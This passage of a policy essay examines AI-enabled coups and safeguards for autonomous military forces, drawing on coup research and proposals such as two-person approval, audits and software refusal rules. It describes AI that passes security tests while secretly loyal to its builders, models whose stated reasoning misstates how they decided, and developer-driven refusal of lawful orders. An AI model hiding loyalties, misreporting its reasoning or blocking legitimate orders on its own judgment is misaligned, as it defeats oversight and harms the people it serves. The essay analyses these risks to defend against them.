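Some of these records should already exist for American systems. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Those records would help explain how a program came to contain a fault, but not why it attacked a particular vessel. To investigate that, investigators need to rerun the same version with the exact input and settings. A language model's later explanation is a poor substitute because it may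 not describe how the system reached its decision.

Munition B destroys itself, so it has to transmit its important records before impact. The machines also need synchronised clocks. If boat C's clock is ten seconds fast, a warning it sent five seconds before the launch will appear to have been sent five seconds after it. Storage is a smaller problem, because ten hours of video at five megabits a second takes up about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Sending all of it over a jammed radio link would be much harder, so the machines should send labels and selected images first and keep the rest on board where they can.

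The owners may also have reasons to alter or withhold evidence. Each machine could calculate a hash of every record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and send it to all three governments. Australia could then keep a sensitive recording secret during the operation but could not change it without the others noticing. Because a hash does not force anyone to produce the recording, the transfer documents should require all three countries and both companies to preserve their records and give them to a joint investigation team. Otherwise Britain could establish that munition B had received a false report but have no right to find out why boat C sent it.

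## Could unified command of autonomous forces be misused?

The invented ferry strike was an accident, but someone who controlled a large autonomous force could also misuse it on purpose, even to seize power at home. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are mainly concerned with future AI that is more capable than people across most fields, which today's drone software is not. Their argument has three steps:

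1. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and those others could refuse.
2. Autonomous forces can do soldiers' work, so a plotter needs fewer people.
3. A few people who control the machines or their software could therefore seize power, even in an established democracy.

Other writers support parts of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with AI-enabled ones that a small group could organise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that soldiers' cooperation matters even when nobody is plotting, because soldiers can refuse particular orders and a government that antagonises them too much risks being overthrown.

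### Did past coups need many people?

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, listed 477 coups and attempted coups between 1950 and 2017. They began with two existing lists, then checked events against newspapers and academic works. They counted a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days, and 229 of them (48 per cent) met that test. Success rates in five other datasets, which use different definitions and periods, range from 40 to 51 per cent.

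To study why some coup attempts succeed, the political scientist Naunihal Singh combined statistics on attempts from 1950 to 2000 with interviews of Ghanaian officers who had fought for or against coups. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers told Singh they had chosen the side more likely to win, whatever their own politics.

Singh models this choice as a coordination game, in which two players prefer different outcomes but both want to be on the same side. Suppose an officer scores 2 points if he and a colleague both back the government, 1 if both back the rebels, and 0 if they split. If he thinks the colleague will join the rebels with probability p, he can expect p points from joining them and 2(1 − p) from staying loyal. He should therefore join if p is more than two thirds, even though he would prefer the coup to fail.

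Plotters therefore need less active support than the first step suggests, as long as most officers believe that resistance is hopeless. The plotters in the Soviet Union in 1991 failed to create that belief. All the high-level officers supported the coup, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. But Boris Yeltsin's supporters spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they cancelled an attack on parliament.

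Singh's case studies are narrow, since seven of the eight come from Ghana. Orbach argues that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a major television station but still lost, partly because angry crowds surrounded their tanks. This criticism strengthens the first step of the argument, because it adds civilians to the people whose cooperation a plotter needs.

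Refusal does not always protect an elected government, however. Army commanders said they would no longer follow the orders of Joseph Estrada, the elected president of the Philippines, before he lost office in 2001, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*

### Do machines reduce that need?

Autonomous forces could remove two restraints on coups: soldiers' ability to refuse orders, and officers' reluctance to risk their soldiers' lives or fire on their own side. Singh heard about this reluctance in many interviews, and it helps explain why coups are rarely bloody. An officer who sends drones does not put soldiers aboard them at risk.

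Shared software would also make refusal all or nothing. Suppose a plot needs 20 units, and each unit's commander has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. All 20 would obey only about 12 per cent of the time. If one program ran all 20 units and had the same chance of refusing, they would all obey 90 per cent of the time. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent and the true difference would be smaller.

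The main objection to the second step is that autonomous forces still need a lot of people. In Ukraine, even a small piloted drone needs several. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that armed forces adopting AI are likely to need more formal procedures, possibly so many that the administration becomes unmanageable. But whether these people can prevent misuse depends on what they know and what they can stop. A technician who charges batteries may not know where the drones are going, whereas a soldier with a rifle usually knows whom they are aiming at.

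Machines could also make some coups harder. Rebels can bluff a garrison by announcing on the radio that they have already won, but a machine that accepts only cryptographically signed orders will not respond to the broadcast. This would mainly hinder officers outside the political elite, who led 286 of the 477 coup attempts that Albrecht and colleagues recorded. They classified leaders by political position instead of rank, so Colonel Nasser of Egypt counts as an outsider in 1952 but as an insider in 1954, when he belonged to the ruling junta.

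Coups by insiders succeed much more often than coups from below, though perhaps partly because insiders can wait for a good opportunity. Automation would probably make coups from below, which are more common, harder and coups by insiders easier. That would be bad for people living under dictatorships, where coups by insiders tend to preserve authoritarian rule, while successful coups from below sometimes lead to democracy.

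### Would control of the machines be enough?

A small group with a drone force would still face the rest of the military, the police and the public. Some rulers keep forces such as presidential guards and militarised police outside the regular army's command so that one force can resist another, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) used data on many countries' security forces over time and 16 case studies, and found that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed. They do this mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Ecuador in 2010 fits this pattern, because the military rescued the president from an attempted coup by the police.

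If De Bruin is right, each drone fleet needs its own people who have a reason to resist and enough control of the software to do so. Separating the fleets is not enough, because drones have no reason to resist anyone.

Counterbalancing also has serious drawbacks. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin (2020) found that it creates resentment in the regular military, which can provoke new coup attempts. It also makes a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said that it can also weaken the military and encourage repression of civilians.

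A reviewer of De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. De Bruin partly agrees, since she also finds that it does not stop people from attempting them. Jonathan Powell, who studied coup-proofing in his doctoral dissertation, was more positive about its effect on coups, but he also found that it can reduce a state's capacity to mobilise against an insurgency.

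A government that wants to divide control of its autonomous forces should probably do so early. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the risk that a military will retaliate against a dictator who splits up his forces, and treats timing as essential. Democracies face less danger of a violent reaction, but taking machines away from an established headquarters would still be harder than withholding some from the start.

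None of this research can be used to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled coup in a country like the United States. Albrecht and colleagues count only attempts by military officers to replace the sitting leader, which leaves out a president who uses the military to stay in office unlawfully, or an engineer who takes over the military's software. Powell and Thyne (2011) include attempts by any elite within the state apparatus, but this would still exclude most company engineers. Recent coups have also happened mostly in poor countries. Of the 29 coups and attempts that the Institute for Advanced Study counted from 2010 onwards, 22 took place in countries in the bottom tier of a UN development ranking.

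The evidence supports the first step well and the second in part. The third depends on how much of a country's force is autonomous and who else can resist. A few people could not hold a large country with today's drones alone, but they might if machines replaced most soldiers and police. Protest might not stop them. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect.

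### The leader, the insider and the outsider

How unified command affects the danger depends on who misuses the force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists three groups that might do so: people already in power, people at the companies that build the systems, and a country's enemies.

A leader with lawful authority may give an unlawful order, such as to use armed drones to keep opposition members out of parliament. A single command makes this danger worse, because the order passes through fewer officers who could refuse it. The danger would be greatest if the command directed operations, and the plans for AutoWarCom leave open whether it would. If the command only supplied forces, the leader would still need a regional commander to use them. However, a single command could also make it easier to hold the leader accountable afterwards, since Congress would know which officer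 to question and where to look for the order.

De Bruin's findings offer little reassurance about misuse by a leader, because counterbalancing protects whoever is in office. A drone force that answered only to the president could serve him as a presidential guard serves a dictator. A leader can be restrained only if some of the forces answer to someone else.

An insider may have hidden access to the machines. Davidson and his co-authors worry that an AI could pass its security tests while being secretly loyal to the people who built it. Sharing software increases this danger more than sharing a commander does. Three commands using one company's model could all have the same hidden flaw, while three unrelated models under one command probably would not share one. A single command might help, because it could afford specialists to check who can sign software updates. But its administrators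 would have access to far more machines than anyone in a single service has now.

An outsider may break into a shared system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an automated military could let the attacker take control of its forces as well as disable them. A single command could raise weaker programmes to one high security standard. But if it halves the chance of a break-in while putting four times as many machines within the intruder's reach, the expected number of captured machines doubles. The command should therefore set common security standards without putting every machine on one network.

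In the hypothetical task force, a US president who ordered an attack on American protesters would have lawful authority only over drone A, because Britain and Australia keep full command of the other two machines. However, a dishonest engineer at the orchestration company could send false tasks to all three. Allied ownership therefore protects much better against misuse by a leader than by an insider, unless British and Australian officers check the tasks independently.

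### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Whom it constrains | How it might fail | Cost in a legitimate emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that refuses clearly unlawful orders | Leaders, and anyone who takes over the command system | It misjudges the order or the situation | It may refuse a lawful order |
| Approval by more than one person | Any one leader, commander or engineer | The approvers share a loyalty or approve out of habit | Delay, especially if someone is out of reach |
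| Separate software suppliers | Insiders and outsiders | The products share a component or a weakness | Slower changes across the force; more mismatches |
| Forces held by separate services or allies | Services constrain a rogue commander; allies also constrain a leader | Services answer to the same president; resistance may turn into fighting | Time to negotiate, and perhaps fewer machines |
| Independent audit | Suppliers and insiders | Auditors miss hidden behaviour or check a version that has since changed | An urgent repair may have to wait |
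| Legislative oversight | Leaders and the command | The majority supports the leader, or members learn too late | Little if lawmakers set rules beforehand; a lot if they must approve each use |

Requiring approval from more than one person can cause less delay than expected. Suppose each approver has a 90 per cent chance of answering in time. If two named people must both approve, the chance that both answer in time is 81 per cent. If any two of four people can approve, the chance that at least two answer in time is 99.6 per cent. The four should come from different organisations, because officers whom the same leader appointed and can dismiss are not very independent of one another.

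Requiring two people to approve every shot would make missile defence too slow to work. A two-person rule suits rarer and less urgent decisions, such as sending armed machines into the country's own cities, removing a limit on their use or changing who may command them. A similar two-key system protected Thor missiles, but it applied only to launch.

Using separate suppliers limits misuse by insiders and outsiders, but it does not stop a president from ordering every supplier's machines to do the same thing. Shared approval limits misuse by leaders, so the two measures work well together.

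Auditors should report to someone outside the command and be able to confirm that each machine runs the version they examined. Behaviour built into a trained model is hard to find, so a clean audit should not reassure anyone too much. In an emergency, the command could install a repair first and have it audited within a few days, provided the repair did not expand what the machines may attack or who may control them.

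Congress would usually be too slow to stop a coup in progress, so it has to act earlier. It could forbid spending on armed autonomous operations inside the country except in defined emergencies, and require notice to both parties' leaders within hours of any exception. A leader planning to break the law might ignore these rules too, but they would help officers and engineers recognise that the order was unlawful.

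### Who should decide what the software refuses?

Soldiers already have to refuse some orders. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, but that presumption does not protect a soldier who obeys a patently illegal one, such as an order to murder prisoners. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to have rules against helping with coups. A system ordered to help with one could simply refuse, or it could refuse and refer the order to a second authorised person. Referral is usually better, because that person can correct a mistaken refusal.

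Mistaken refusals would be common even with good software. If a force receives 10,000 lawful orders a day and the software wrongly refuses one in 1,000, its commanders will see ten mistaken refusals a day. They may come to assume that any refusal is a mistake, even when it is correct. The list of forbidden actions should therefore be short.

It should also avoid questions that software cannot resolve. Federal law generally bars the US Army from enforcing civilian law, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use troops at home in some circumstances. Software on a drone over an American city cannot determine whether those circumstances exist, and even judges might disagree. A ban on attacking unarmed people in a legislature is much easier to apply.

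The most serious objection is that letting software refuse orders moves power from an elected government to developers. In practice, whoever trains the model decides which orders it treats as unlawful. A developer might also make the model refuse a lawful operation that the company dislikes, as the Pentagon feared Anthropic might.

The legislature could publish a list of forbidden actions and require every supplier's software to pass the same tests. Developers would still have some discretion, because no set of tests covers every possible order, but comparing several suppliers' products would expose many unusual refusals.

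A second reply is that software that never refuses orders is not neutral either, because it gives more power to whoever holds the command credentials, whether an elected leader or an intruder. Elected governments have always depended on soldiers who could refuse, so a machine that obeys every order would give those governments a power they have never had.

The ability to refuse an order also differs from the ability to give one, because a developer that keeps its drones on the ground has not seized power, though its refusal could lose a battle. Refusal therefore makes most sense for domestic operations, where a few minutes' delay will seldom be disastrous, and least sense for missile defence.

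These replies are persuasive only if developers do not write the rules alone, and American policy makes that hard to arrange. Under NSPM-11, the executive branch would in practice have to approve any major change to a supplier's model. A president would therefore have to accept a limit on his own orders, and a later president could have it removed. Congress could make the limit more durable by writing it into law and requiring public notice before any change.
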